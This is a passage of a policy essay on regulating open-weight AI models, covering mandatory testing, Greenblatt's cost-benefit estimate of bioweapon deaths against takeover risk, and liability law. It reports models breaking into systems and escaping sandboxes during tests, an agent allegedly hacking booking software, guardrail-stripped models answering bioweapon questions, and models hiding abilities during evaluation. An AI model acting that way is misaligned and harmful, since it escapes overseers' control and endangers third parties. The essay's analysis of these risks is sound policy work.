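Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, calls a ban on open models a terrible idea in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). But he objects that the Trump administration's voluntary safety reviews apparently leave those models out. He argues that any company that develops an AI model should have to reduce the model's foreseeable risks to an acceptable level, and that publishing the weights is a separate business decision that shouldn't excuse the company from that duty.

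MacCarthy's best example is Meta. Its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another organisation's systems during a test, and in August Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense to let Meta test the new version less rigorously just because strangers will be able to download it. By his argument, an exemption for open models would need some other justification even if they were only as dangerous as closed ones.

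One possible justification for leaving guardrails out of open models is that they are pointless, because users can remove them, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit, asked a Chinese open-weight model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, though this doesn't show whether its instructions would have worked. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safety features from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation, and that this is no reason to leave them out.

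Guardrails on an open model are worth having even though users can remove them, since they stop careless users and lazy criminals. But they are harder to enforce than a closed model's. A developer that sells fine-tuning of a closed model can inspect the training data and close the customer's account, while someone who retrains a downloaded model doesn't need anyone's permission. If regulators tested an open model only with its guardrails on, they would learn little about the version a determined attacker would use.

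It is better to test the model with its guardrails off. This gives open developers fewer ways to meet the same duty to protect outsiders. Suppose two companies train equally capable models that can explain how to make a dangerous virus. The company that keeps its model closed might pass by showing that filters on its servers reliably catch such requests. The company that wants to publish its model can't rely on filters, so it would have to remove the knowledge from the model or withhold the weights.

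MacCarthy would ban dangerous models that fail a mandatory review. He thinks the government could enforce the ban on sites such as Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, even though some criminals would still find copies elsewhere. He also wants the United States to require every model sold there to pass its reviews. American negotiators could then offer access to the US market in talks with China on shared safety rules, whereas exempting open models would grant that access without getting anything in return.

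### Would testing amount to a ban?

Some supporters of open models believe mandatory testing would amount to prohibition. In *Anthropic posted cringe on main* (2026), the blogger Xe Iaso calls mandatory safety testing "functionally a ban" and complains that Amodei never explained what the tests would involve. Iaso expects officials to review models before release, which would keep the benefits of AI inside large companies. Iaso also predicts, without offering evidence, that such a rule would burst the AI investment bubble and take most of the American economy with it.

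A threshold aimed at the most capable models would probably still allow much of what Iaso wants to protect. Iaso runs a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen at home, partly to summarise chat messages without sending them to anyone. That model is about one-eightieth the size of Kimi K3, so the threshold would be very unlikely to affect it or most of the other private, routine uses that Iaso describes.

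The objection is stronger for the best open models. A rule that doesn't mention open weights could still ban them near the frontier if no open model there could meet it. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, found Amodei's statement ambiguous because it supported open models without dangerous capabilities, while the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If regulators then blocked every model with those abilities, no developer could release open weights at the frontier unless it found a way to remove them from the model.

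Whether the danger is real matters more than whether this counts as a ban. If a model would help strangers cause a disaster, a rule that keeps its weights off the internet does what its supporters wanted. If regulators set the threshold so low that ordinary programming skill counts as a hacking danger, they would hold back useful models for little benefit. In the summer of 2026, nobody could tell which was more likely. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, the United States had no detailed safety standards even for its own models. Amodei could have answered Iaso better by giving an example of a test and the score at which an open model would fail it.

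Masnick's headline claims that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". This fits the proposal on distillation better than the one on testing. Masnick sees distillation as learning from another model's answers, not as theft. Amodei's own argument partly supports the headline, since he says distillation makes Chinese models much better than they would otherwise be. If he's right, a successful crackdown would mean worse open models, even for people who only want to summarise their notes.

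According to Stout, Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's complaint is legitimate, but Stout argues that the failure was in its account security, and that a closed company can detect such copying long before any regulator could. The fraud would be just as wrong if the laboratories kept their weights private, so it isn't a reason to restrict open release.

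### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends rules meant to protect the public towards its own interests. Axios reports that critics including Sacks see this danger in tighter scrutiny of open models, because safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. In July, Sacks said on the *All-In* podcast that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition", but his complaint was about attempts to label Chinese models as stolen, not about mandatory testing.

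The worry that testing requirements would favor large companies is sound, because testing costs money and a rich company can hire specialists and lawyers more easily than a small team can. Mishcon de Reya makes this point even though it finds Anthropic's position defensible in principle. Stout warns that a ban on open models would legally protect a few American firms from competition. Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argues that these firms should win customers with better products instead of asking the government to shut out open-source rivals. Both complaints apply more to a ban than to tests that Anthropic would also have to pass.

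Safety advocates reply that small developers would be exempt. Mishcon de Reya considers this a genuine attempt to meet the objection and calls a threshold based on capability "the right structure". Such a threshold should spare newcomers most of the burden, because a company that can afford to train a model near the frontier can probably afford to have it tested.

The exemption is less helpful to small companies that build on large models. A startup with ten employees might fine-tune Kimi K3 to draft contracts and publish the result. Its own training may have cost very little, but the model it started from would be far above any likely threshold. Requiring a full test of every modified version could stop much of the adaptation that makes open weights valuable, while exempting all of them would let a developer avoid the test by leaving the last stage of training to a smaller partner. Amodei's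 July statement doesn't address this, and lawmakers would have to decide which changes are large enough to require a new test.

Sacks argued in September for disciplining AI developers through product liability rather than an approval regime, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. This accepts more of the externality argument than his attacks on Anthropic suggest. If a court can make the orchard owner pay for the bees, she'll think harder about spraying. Liability also doesn't require an official to approve plans in advance, so an established company has less opportunity to capture the process.

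Liability works less well when the damage exceeds what the developer can pay, or when the developer is in a country whose courts won't enforce the judgment. A pandemic could create both problems. Compensation also comes after the harm, so it is a poor remedy for mass deaths, even if it is a reasonable one for stolen data. The capture objection is therefore a good reason to keep testing narrow and to use liability for ordinary harms, but there is still a case for testing the few models that might contribute to a catastrophe.

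### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic sells access to closed models at premium prices, and it reached a valuation of $965 billion in May, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). It was also preparing to sell shares to the public. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The real AI doomsday scenario?* connects Amodei's warnings about open models with the valuation his company hopes for. Amodei concedes that a ban on Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition, but insists this has never been his goal.

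His actions give him some support. He opposed the ban, the measure that would have helped Anthropic most directly, and his testing rule would cover Anthropic's own models. The company also endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without these requirements, Axios reported. None of this proves that Anthropic is disinterested, since it can afford the tests and could gain customers if strong open models failed them. Its commercial interest is plainer in its proposals on chips and distillation, which would hold back its Chinese competitors.

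A company's motives are a reason to check its evidence, but they don't make a sound argument wrong. If an orchard owner's pesticide kills a neighbour's bees, the neighbour has an obvious interest in complaining, but the complaint is still true. Critics would have to apply the same suspicion to Nvidia, which profits when open models spread.

Anthropic's interest matters more when someone chooses a threshold, designs a test or decides whether a rival has failed, because small technical choices can then be worth billions of dollars. Mishcon de Reya concludes that AI laboratories shouldn't set the thresholds alone. An independent public body would be better, though officials can also misuse the power to block a model. The government forced Fable and Mythos off the market over a security flaw whose seriousness Anthropic disputed.

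## The case for accepting early harm from open models to reduce larger risks later

Some people who expect dangerous open-weight models to cause many deaths still don't want to campaign against their release. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that publishing models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 expected deaths a year. This figure is an average weighted by probability. In most years nobody would die, but in a very few years millions would. Greenblatt concluded that the releases would still probably do more good than harm, because they would help people prevent something worse.

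### Greenblatt's argument

Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4 and said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Greenblatt thought other companies' models had reached this level or soon would, since several outscored expert virologists on the best public test. He gave perhaps a 35% chance that OpenAI's o3, in skilled hands, had already reached it. An open-weight model with the same ability could therefore be expected soon.

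He most feared AI takeover, in which systems able to do all human intellectual work escape human control and possibly kill most or all people. He put the chance of this at roughly 30%. With so many lives at stake, even slightly reducing that risk could outweigh many earlier deaths. He argued that open weights reduce it by helping safety researchers outside the AI companies, who can retrain a published model as they like, study a version that never refuses, and examine its internal calculations. He also expected open models to make the public more aware of what AI can do, which might lead to precautions against takeover and AI-assisted coups.

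Greenblatt did not advocate such releases. He called them "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and said that a company publishing such a model would be taking a "unilateral and aggressive" step. But he argued that people who worry most about takeover shouldn't lobby against open models at this level, because the releases probably help their cause and opposing the supporters of open models would hurt them politically. He still wanted them to press companies to test their models properly, keep their safety promises, support checks on orders of synthetic DNA, and filter virology out of the training data, which he guessed might cut the risk by half or two-thirds.

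### How he reached 100,000 deaths a year

Greenblatt took Covid-19, which he says killed around 30 million people, as his model of a serious pandemic. He thought open models at this level would raise the chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year, meaning 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points gives:

30,000,000 × 0.001 = 30,000 expected deaths a year

That is less than a third of his total. If every pandemic killed 30 million people, the yearly chance would have to rise by about 0.33 percentage points to produce 100,000 expected deaths a year, or one extra pandemic every 300 years. If the chance rose by only 0.2 points, pandemics would have to kill 50 million people on average to produce the same number. Greenblatt allows for this by describing pandemic deaths as heavy-tailed, meaning a few extreme events account for much of the total. He also worried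 that one notorious attack could inspire imitators, as mass shootings in the United States have.

Greenblatt then converted the deaths into money. At $1 million to $10 million per life, a range meant to include wider economic damage, 100,000 deaths a year would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. To offset that, publishing the weights would have to raise GDP by around 0.1% to 1% more than offering the same model only through a company's servers. He doubted that it would. Without their effect on the risk of takeover, he would have judged these releases harmful, despite any benefits to competition and customer choice.

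A commenter on the post compared the estimate with deaths from ordinary pandemics. The commenter calculated that epidemics and pandemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population a year between 1900 and 2023, or 2.36 million expected deaths a year for the 8.23 billion people alive in 2025. Another 100,000 deaths would raise that total by 4.24% and add about a one in 82,000 yearly risk for each person. These comparisons make the number look small, but unlike deaths from a natural pandemic, these would follow from a developer's choice to publish a model.

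Other readers questioned the probability itself. One reply on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, said 0.1% seemed too low. Another pointed out that terrorists rarely try to do the most damage they can. It cited a contest run by the security expert Bruce Schneier, which collected plenty of cheap, destructive ideas that terrorists haven't used. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* adds that American universities produce nearly 10,000 biology and biomedical PhDs a year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history is the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people.

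Greenblatt answered that a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify such a low probability. He's right that 25 years without such an event can't refute him, since an event with a 0.33% chance each year has about a 92% chance of not happening in that time. But the record does suggest that the risk started low, which matters if AI multiplies it. In *My picture of the present in AI* (April 2026), Greenblatt guessed that publicly released models, with their safeguards, had at most doubled the risk of bioterrorism. If the chance of a deliberate Covid-scale pandemic had been 0.05% a year, doubling it would add 15,000 expected deaths a year. He thought the best models would help would-be attackers much more without safeguards, but that nobody knew how much more.

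The estimate is therefore very rough. Greenblatt said it was similar to relevant experts' estimates and that he knew of more formal models, based on expert surveys, that weren't yet public. The estimate also assumes that closed models have good safeguards against helping with biological weapons. If attackers could trick a closed model into giving the same help, publishing the weights would add fewer deaths.

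### What safety research gains from open weights

One critic replied that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's V3 and R1, two of the largest open-weight models of the time, and had worked mostly with much smaller models of 8 billion or 32 billion parameters. If so, a developer could hold back its largest models and preserve most of the benefit to research by publishing its small ones. Small models become dangerous later than large ones. The critic also thought developers could more easily filter biology from the training data of small models, because customers mainly want these models for narrower work such as mathematics and coding.

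Greenblatt conceded that further open models might make basically no difference to safety research. But he noted that researchers did use a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and he expected them to move to somewhat larger ones. *Some thoughts on open-source AI (copied over from a recent twitter thread)* calls open models key to progress in interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. This is good evidence for publishing some capable models, but it doesn't show that researchers need the most dangerous one.

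Closed developers could also give researchers much of what they need by letting approved outsiders retrain a model, switch off its refusals and record its internal activity on the company's own machines. Greenblatt wrote that better access of this kind would make the benefits of open weights "substantially lower". Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes its own Inkling models, takes a middle position in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). It favours staged releases and collaboration with safety researchers, and wants developers to choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each step.

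When a company sets the terms of access to its models, it can limit what outsiders see and publish. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR staff reviewed internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. A researcher with a downloaded model doesn't need the developer's permission to publish. Better access to closed models could replace much of the research benefit of open ones, but only if companies had to grant it on terms that protected critics.

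The benefit to public awareness looks weaker. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calls METR's findings the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. The findings came from inside a closed company, and published weights could not have revealed them. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that people who looked only at publicly available models could still argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump at Mythos. Open models trail closed ones by months, so they mostly demonstrate abilities that the public could already see in commercial products. Disclosure rules for closed laboratories would probably do more to inform people.

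### How much depends on the risk of takeover

Greenblatt put expected deaths from takeover and other AI risks at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.65 billion of 8.23 billion people. If a year of open releases caused 100,000 deaths, it would have to prevent about one in 16,000 of those expected deaths to save as many lives as were lost. If expected deaths were 2% of humanity, it would have to prevent about one in 1,600 of them, and at 0.1%, more than one in 100.

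A person could therefore think takeover much less likely than Greenblatt's 30% and still accept his conclusion, as long as open weights reduce the risk by any noticeable amount. But nobody can measure an effect as small as one part in 16,000. If open weights *increased* the risk by that amount, they would double the expected deaths instead of offsetting them. The conclusion depends mostly on whether open release makes takeover more or less likely, and Greenblatt says he did not fully justify his answer.

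Open release could plausibly make takeover more likely. Greenblatt himself noted that open models could help outsiders build more capable AI, though he also suggested, more speculatively, that they might slow progress by cutting the largest companies' revenue. One reader warned that publication gives more actors access to nearly the best capabilities. North Korea, for example, probably couldn't build a frontier model from scratch but might be able to retrain a published one for dangerous purposes. The same reader thought that Covid-19 had made societies worse at making decisions, and wondered whether a surge in bioterrorism would do so again just when governments had to deal with advanced AI.

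Greenblatt also said that he probably wouldn't accept the deaths if he expected governments and companies to handle future risks reasonably well. So a reader who trusts those institutions more than he does has less reason to accept them, even if that reader agrees with him about how dangerous uncontrolled AI would be.

### Who could consent to the risk

Even if open release saves lives overall, whoever makes that choice must have the right to make it. A patient may reasonably take a drug that has a one-in-82,000 chance of killing her if it protects her from a much likelier danger. That reasoning doesn't entitle the manufacturer to put the drug in the water supply. Greenblatt's description of a release as unilateral and aggressive reflects this difference. He made an exception for a decision by an impartial and legitimate third party with no conflict of interest, and suggested a citizens'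 assembly, a representative group of ordinary people who study the evidence before deciding.

An assembly would be far better placed to accept this risk for others than a company that profits from publication, but a pandemic wouldn't stay in the country that approved the release. Americans could perhaps accept a risk for one another through their own institutions, but not for people in Kenya, who had no vote and might get vaccines later. Convincing consent would need an international body, or at least agreement among many governments.

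If Greenblatt is right about takeover, the people at risk would also share the benefit. His case therefore differs from that of a developer who makes money while strangers bear the harm, and consent is at least conceivable. But that consent would depend on a probability of takeover about which informed people disagree widely. Refusing to publish would also leave the public exposed to risks it was never asked about, because closed laboratories are building systems that Greenblatt thinks could kill most of humanity. An assembly would therefore need to consider closed models as well as open ones.

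### When open release would become harmful

Greenblatt named three abilities that would probably turn him against publishing a model's weights:

- **Speeding up AI research.** He suggested a threshold of perhaps 1.5 times faster algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in the methods for building AI, apart from the use of more chips. Anyone with enough computing power could use such a model to build a stronger one.
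- **Autonomous replication and adaptation.** A model with this ability could copy itself to other machines, keep itself running and adjust to obstacles. Breaking out of a sandbox, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026, is only one of the skills it would need.
- **Research on new biological weapons.** A model that significantly accelerated this work would raise the danger well beyond helping amateurs with known agents, though Greenblatt was less certain here than about AI research.

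Closed models have probably passed the threshold for AI research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. According to Lorica, the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when they include other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier work.

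METR's number describes overall progress, so it needs converting before anyone can compare it with Greenblatt's threshold. Suppose that better algorithms normally provide a share *f* of progress, while more computing power and data provide the rest at an unchanged rate. If overall progress speeds up *s* times, algorithmic progress must speed up by:

*a* = (*s* − (1 − *f*)) / *f*

In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt put *f* at perhaps 60% to 80%. Doubling overall progress then requires algorithms to improve 2.25 to 2.7 times as fast, close to the two to three times that Cotra calculated. Counting only the 80% that METR attributes to AI lowers the result to between 2 and 2.3. Even the more cautious 1.4 gives about 1.4 to 1.5 after the same adjustment, which is roughly at the threshold, and only the bottom of METR's range is clearly below it.

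This seems to have happened within a few months. In April, Greenblatt thought AI had sped up overall progress by only 1.15 or 1.2 times, and algorithmic progress by 1.2 to 1.3 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

If closed models reached Greenblatt's level between July and October 2026, open models might follow between October 2026 and May 2027, based on Raschka's estimate of a lag of about three months in general ability and Barry's of six to seven months in hacking. Neither estimate measures skill at AI research. Open models could well take longer, because Anthropic's speed-up came partly from models it had not released. A downloaded model would help a laboratory with thousands of chips far more than a hobbyist with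 one.

Still, Greenblatt's case for tolerating open releases may apply for only a short time. By mid-2027, the best open models could have an ability that he expected would make releasing them harmful, even if they have not yet caused any of the deaths he predicted.

### Whether to wait for a smaller disaster

Greenblatt was unsure about campaigning against open releases even above these thresholds. He guessed that large companies and governments would probably stop publishing such capable models on their own, though he acknowledged that companies could have commercial reasons to continue. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 because of its hacking abilities, which fits his guess. A critic replied on LessWrong that a dangerous model might hide its abilities during testing, leading its developer to publish it by mistake. The critic wanted some people to oppose open release early, so that others would take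 them seriously after something went wrong. Greenblatt had already rejected a similar argument about setting precedents because it would require a lot of effort for a doubtful gain.

Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten in August 2026 that governments resist preparing for disasters but react strongly once a small one has happened. He concluded that safety advocates should save their political influence for dangers that give no warning. He counted AI takeover among these because a hostile superintelligence would hide its plans until it was ready. By contrast, he expected criminal hacking to do billions of dollars of damage and provoke a ban long before it destroyed the internet. He expected bioterrorism to follow the same pattern, since AI would make attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, and even two deaths from an AI-assisted anthrax attack would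 make governments act.

Alexander admitted that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no attempted attack between those two stages. He thought it more likely that AI would make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking would alert governments even if no attack occurred. However, a ban after the first attack would leave the model that made it possible in circulation. Waiting for that attack is a reasonable risk with anthrax, which doesn't spread between people, but the first successful attack with a contagious virus could start the pandemic that accounts for most of Greenblatt's expected deaths.

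## Who answers for harm in law once weights are public

Banning a model after an attack does not compensate the people already hurt. They can seek compensation in court, but first they have to work out whom to sue. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a small case in which an Australian wanted a place in an exercise class that was already full. The AI agent he asked for help allegedly broke into the reservation software and gave him a place that somebody else had booked. A court could divide the blame among the company that made the model, the cloud provider, the firm that built the agent and the user who gave it the task, but open models make that division harder.

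### From the developer to the victim

A single company often trains, hosts and sells a closed model, so victims have an obvious company to sue. Publishing the weights splits this work among parties that may never have dealt with one another. *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026) argues that each party should answer for the choices it controlled. Buytaert founded Drupal, a free program for running websites. Its developers fix its security flaws but don't answer for what people publish with it. The law already divides responsibility roughly according to control.

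| Party | What it can prevent | Legal duties | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Before release, most misuse of the model; afterwards, very little | Reasonable care; tests and reports for the largest models | Damages, fines, reputation |
| Hosting site | Easy access to a copy it knows is dangerous | Mainly to act on reports of illegal material | Its legal protection, if it ignores a report |
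| Downstream modifier | Any danger that its own changes add | Reasonable care; in the EU, some of a developer's duties after heavy retraining | Damages, if anyone can identify it |
| Product builder | Many accidents, by limiting what the model can reach | Reasonable care; a product without defects | Damages, customers |
| End user | Their own misuse | Criminal law; reasonable care | Liberty and money, if caught |
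| Victim | Some attacks, through updates and backups | Security rules for its trade | Health, money and data; part of its compensation, if it was careless |

Buytaert thinks the debate neglects product builders. A model can write a command that deletes a database, but the command runs only if somebody has given the model access. He compares this with drink-driving rules, which limit how much drivers may drink, require bars to be licensed and, in many states, let a victim sue a bar that served a visibly drunk customer.

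A criminal with a private copy may fill several of these roles alone by fine-tuning away the refusals, connecting the model to hacking tools and starting the attack. No careful product builder then stands between the developer and the victim. The hosting site may not be worth suing either. In the United States it would probably invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from most claims over what their users post, though it is unclear whether the law covers model weights. EU law protects a host that doesn't know it is storing illegal material, provided it removes the material promptly once it finds out.

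### What a permissive licence disclaims

The MIT licence, which Z.ai used for GLM-5.2, provides the software "as is", so the developer doesn't promise that the model works or suits any particular purpose. It also excludes the authors' liability for any claim or damages, whether in contract or in *tort*, the branch of law that lets people sue over injuries and other civil wrongs. If a company builds an ordering system on GLM-5.2 and the system loses orders, the company will have trouble recovering its losses from Z.ai.

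The MIT licence's disclaimer can bind only people who accept the licence. It may stop a downloader from suing the developer, but a hospital that never downloaded the model hasn't given up its right to sue. The licence also doesn't require downloaders to repay the developer if an outsider sues, so the developer can't use it to pass the cost on to them.

A developer does not escape liability by giving its model away, either. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, traces the idea that open-source developers deserve special treatment to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits over their own carelessness. A charity that runs a soup kitchen still has to keep its meat cold, and Choi thinks developers who donate code or models to the public should likewise have to take ordinary care.

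### Negligence and the criminal in between

Negligence means failing to take the care that a reasonable person would take in the same position. The claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and caused the harm by doing so. Negligence is the claim most likely to apply to a developer that publishes weights, because it doesn't require a contract or a sale.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives a common but disputed formula, in which conduct is negligent if:

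*P* × *L* > *B*

*P* is the probability of harm, *L* is the size of the loss and *B* is the benefit of the conduct, so developers can argue that AI is useful enough to outweigh even large risks. In the version many American judges know, *B* is instead the cost of the precaution that the defendant skipped. Under that version, the general usefulness of AI does not excuse skipping a cheap test, since the test would have left most of that usefulness intact.

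Suppose a developer could spend $2 million testing a model with its guardrails off and removing the worst of what it finds. If this would cut the chance of a $1 billion attack by one percentage point, it would save an expected $10 million (0.01 × $1 billion), so skipping it would be negligent. Now suppose that only withholding the weights would help, at a cost of $300 million in lost benefits to clinics, researchers and businesses. Publishing wouldn't be negligent if it raised the chance of the attack by one percentage point, but it would be if it raised it by more than 30. Courts won't have figures this precise, but the comparison suggests that developers are more likely to lose a case for skipping a test than for publishing the weights.

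A developer will argue that a criminal caused the harm, but this defence is weaker if the crime was foreseeable. Lawyers call it *novus actus interveniens*, a new act that breaks the chain between the defendant's conduct and the injury. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, cites a standard summary of American law under which a crime doesn't excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because of the risk of that crime. In 2008, for example, Florida's highest court held that an organisation storing anthrax had a duty to guard against somebody stealing it and using it to kill.

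Courts are more lenient about ordinary goods. Car dealers, for example, have no duty to check that their customers hold driving licences, even though some will obviously drive badly. A model that drafts letters and writes code is more like a car, while one that can guide a novice through making a pandemic virus is more like anthrax. Most frontier models can do a lot of useful work and some dangerous work, so judges could reasonably disagree about which comparison to use.

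*The AI Criminal Mastermind* would allow a developer to blame someone who jailbreaks a model, or tricks it past its guardrails, only if the jailbreak is sophisticated. Otherwise a developer could build weak guardrails and then blame whoever broke them. This defence would give little protection to developers who release open weights, because they know that people can fine-tune away a model's refusals. Ramakrishnan calls indefensible the view, held by some people in the industry, that developers should owe nothing for misuse. He leaves open how much they should owe, and accepts that courts may need to limit the duty so that developers don't stop offering useful models.

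Causation may be the hardest thing for a victim to prove. Besides showing that the developer skipped its tests and that a criminal used the model, the victim must show that testing would have changed what the developer released, and that this change would have prevented the harm. Courts sometimes relax the requirement. In a 1998 case, a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. Ramakrishnan expects judges to need rules like this when a model may have enabled a cyberattack but the evidence is unclear. Such rules would help only a victim who can show which model the attacker used.

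### Liability without fault

Under *strict liability* a defendant pays even if it was careful. According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), courts usually apply it to abnormally dangerous activities and to many questions about defective products. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* suggests extending it to AI, so that a victim could recover from either a model's user or the company hosting it. Judges would no longer have to decide what careful AI development looks like. But the article concedes that the argument is untested in court and isn't certain to win.

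Ramakrishnan objects that a general rule of this kind would reach too far. If a model taught programming so well that a beginner learned enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet, the developer would have to pay for the theft, although it had only built a model that teaches well. If a university retrained a model to diagnose rare diseases, did it badly and harmed a patient, it would be odd to make the original developer pay unless it had reason to distrust the university. Since a release also has benefits that the developer isn't paid for, making developers pay for every harm could prevent releases that do more good than harm.

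*Product liability* covers harm from defective products, and the victim doesn't always have to prove carelessness. The defect may be a manufacturing fault, a bad design or a missing warning. For design defects, though, the American rule has moved closer to negligence. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that manufacturers used to face strict liability, but an influential 1998 restatement of the law tells courts to weigh a design's risks against its usefulness.

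American courts haven't settled whether a model is a product. In 2025, in a case brought after a teenager's suicide, a federal court in Florida held that Character Technologies' chatbots were products. The judge also let claims against Google go ahead. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* explains that Google's cloud service had supplied specialised chips that the chatbots needed. A cloud company that runs somebody else's open-weight model might therefore be sued as well as the developer. The judge was deciding only whether the case could continue, not who was to blame.

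Those chatbots ran on a hosted service. By early December 2026, no court appeared to have ruled on whether the developer of an open-weight model is liable for what a stranger did with a downloaded copy. It is also unclear whether American product liability covers free weights, because it requires a sale or commercial distribution. Ramakrishnan thinks free weights arguably qualify if the developer published them for commercial advantage, for instance to increase demand for something else it sells. Without a commercial motive they almost certainly don't, and the victim would have to rely on negligence.

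The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and lets injured people claim without proving fault. Judges can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes it too hard to prove. A manufacturer can't use a contract or licence to avoid liability to an injured person. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market is liable as a manufacturer.

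However, the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. If a business builds such software into its own product, the business is liable for the defect, not the volunteers who wrote the software. This works well when a hospital scheduling system contains a hobbyist's model. It is less clear whether the exemption applies when a large company gives away a model's weights but charges for hosted access to the same model. The directive treats charging a price, or taking personal data in exchange, as a sign of commercial activity, and a plain download may involve neither.

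### Defendants who can't be found or can't pay

A court can order a criminal to pay for all the damage, but victims can't collect if nobody knows who the criminal is. The person who removed the guardrails may also be anonymous, or may be a student with no money. Lawyers call defendants who can't pay *judgment-proof*.

Victims have more reason to sue the developer because it may be the only party they can identify that has the money to pay. Some American states follow a rule called joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full amount from any one of several wrongdoers. A developer that contributed only a little to the harm could then have to pay for all of it. This helps victims but makes the developer's costs hard to predict. Ramakrishnan adds that insurers would struggle to price the risk because people can misuse a general-purpose model in so many ways.

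*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting developers that join a private oversight scheme from tort claims over what users do with their models. Developers would still be liable for harm from their own use of a model and for breaking statutes. This would encourage companies to join, but it would leave a victim such as a hospital worse off when it can't find the attacker. The paper's milder alternative would presume that the developer isn't liable but let the victim prove otherwise, which seems fairer.

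Lawsuits can also discourage the testing that safety advocates want, because a record that a developer found a danger and released the model anyway would help a victim's lawyers. Bloomberg Government, however, advises companies that test records are a crucial defence. Liability can thus encourage careful developers to keep records while giving careless ones a reason not to test. Ramakrishnan therefore concludes that lawsuits can't replace rules requiring developers to investigate risks before anyone is hurt.

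### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them for regulators and for businesses that build on them. It exempts free and open-source models from this requirement unless they pose *systemic risk*, meaning their capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk if a model was trained with more than a set amount of computation. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. Under European Commission guidelines, a model also doesn't qualify for the exemption if its licence makes some users get a separate commercial agreement, which would apparently rule out Kimi K3.

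Developers can use the voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) from the AI Office, the EU's AI regulator, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its signatories promise to decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable before they release it. They also promise to protect the weights until they publish or delete them. This security promise doesn't cover a model that is less capable than one already available for download, so each strong open release also relaxes the code's security requirements for weaker closed models. Signatories must still monitor their models after release, though developers of open-weight models will see much less than developers of closed ones.

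A person who modifies a model can become the provider of a new one, but their duties cover only the modification. Under the Commission's guidelines, this generally happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the rule exempts small companies that adapt models for honest purposes, but also most people who make models dangerous.

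The European Commission can fine developers under the EU AI Act, but the Act gives victims no right to compensation. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make compensation claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

### What California and New York require

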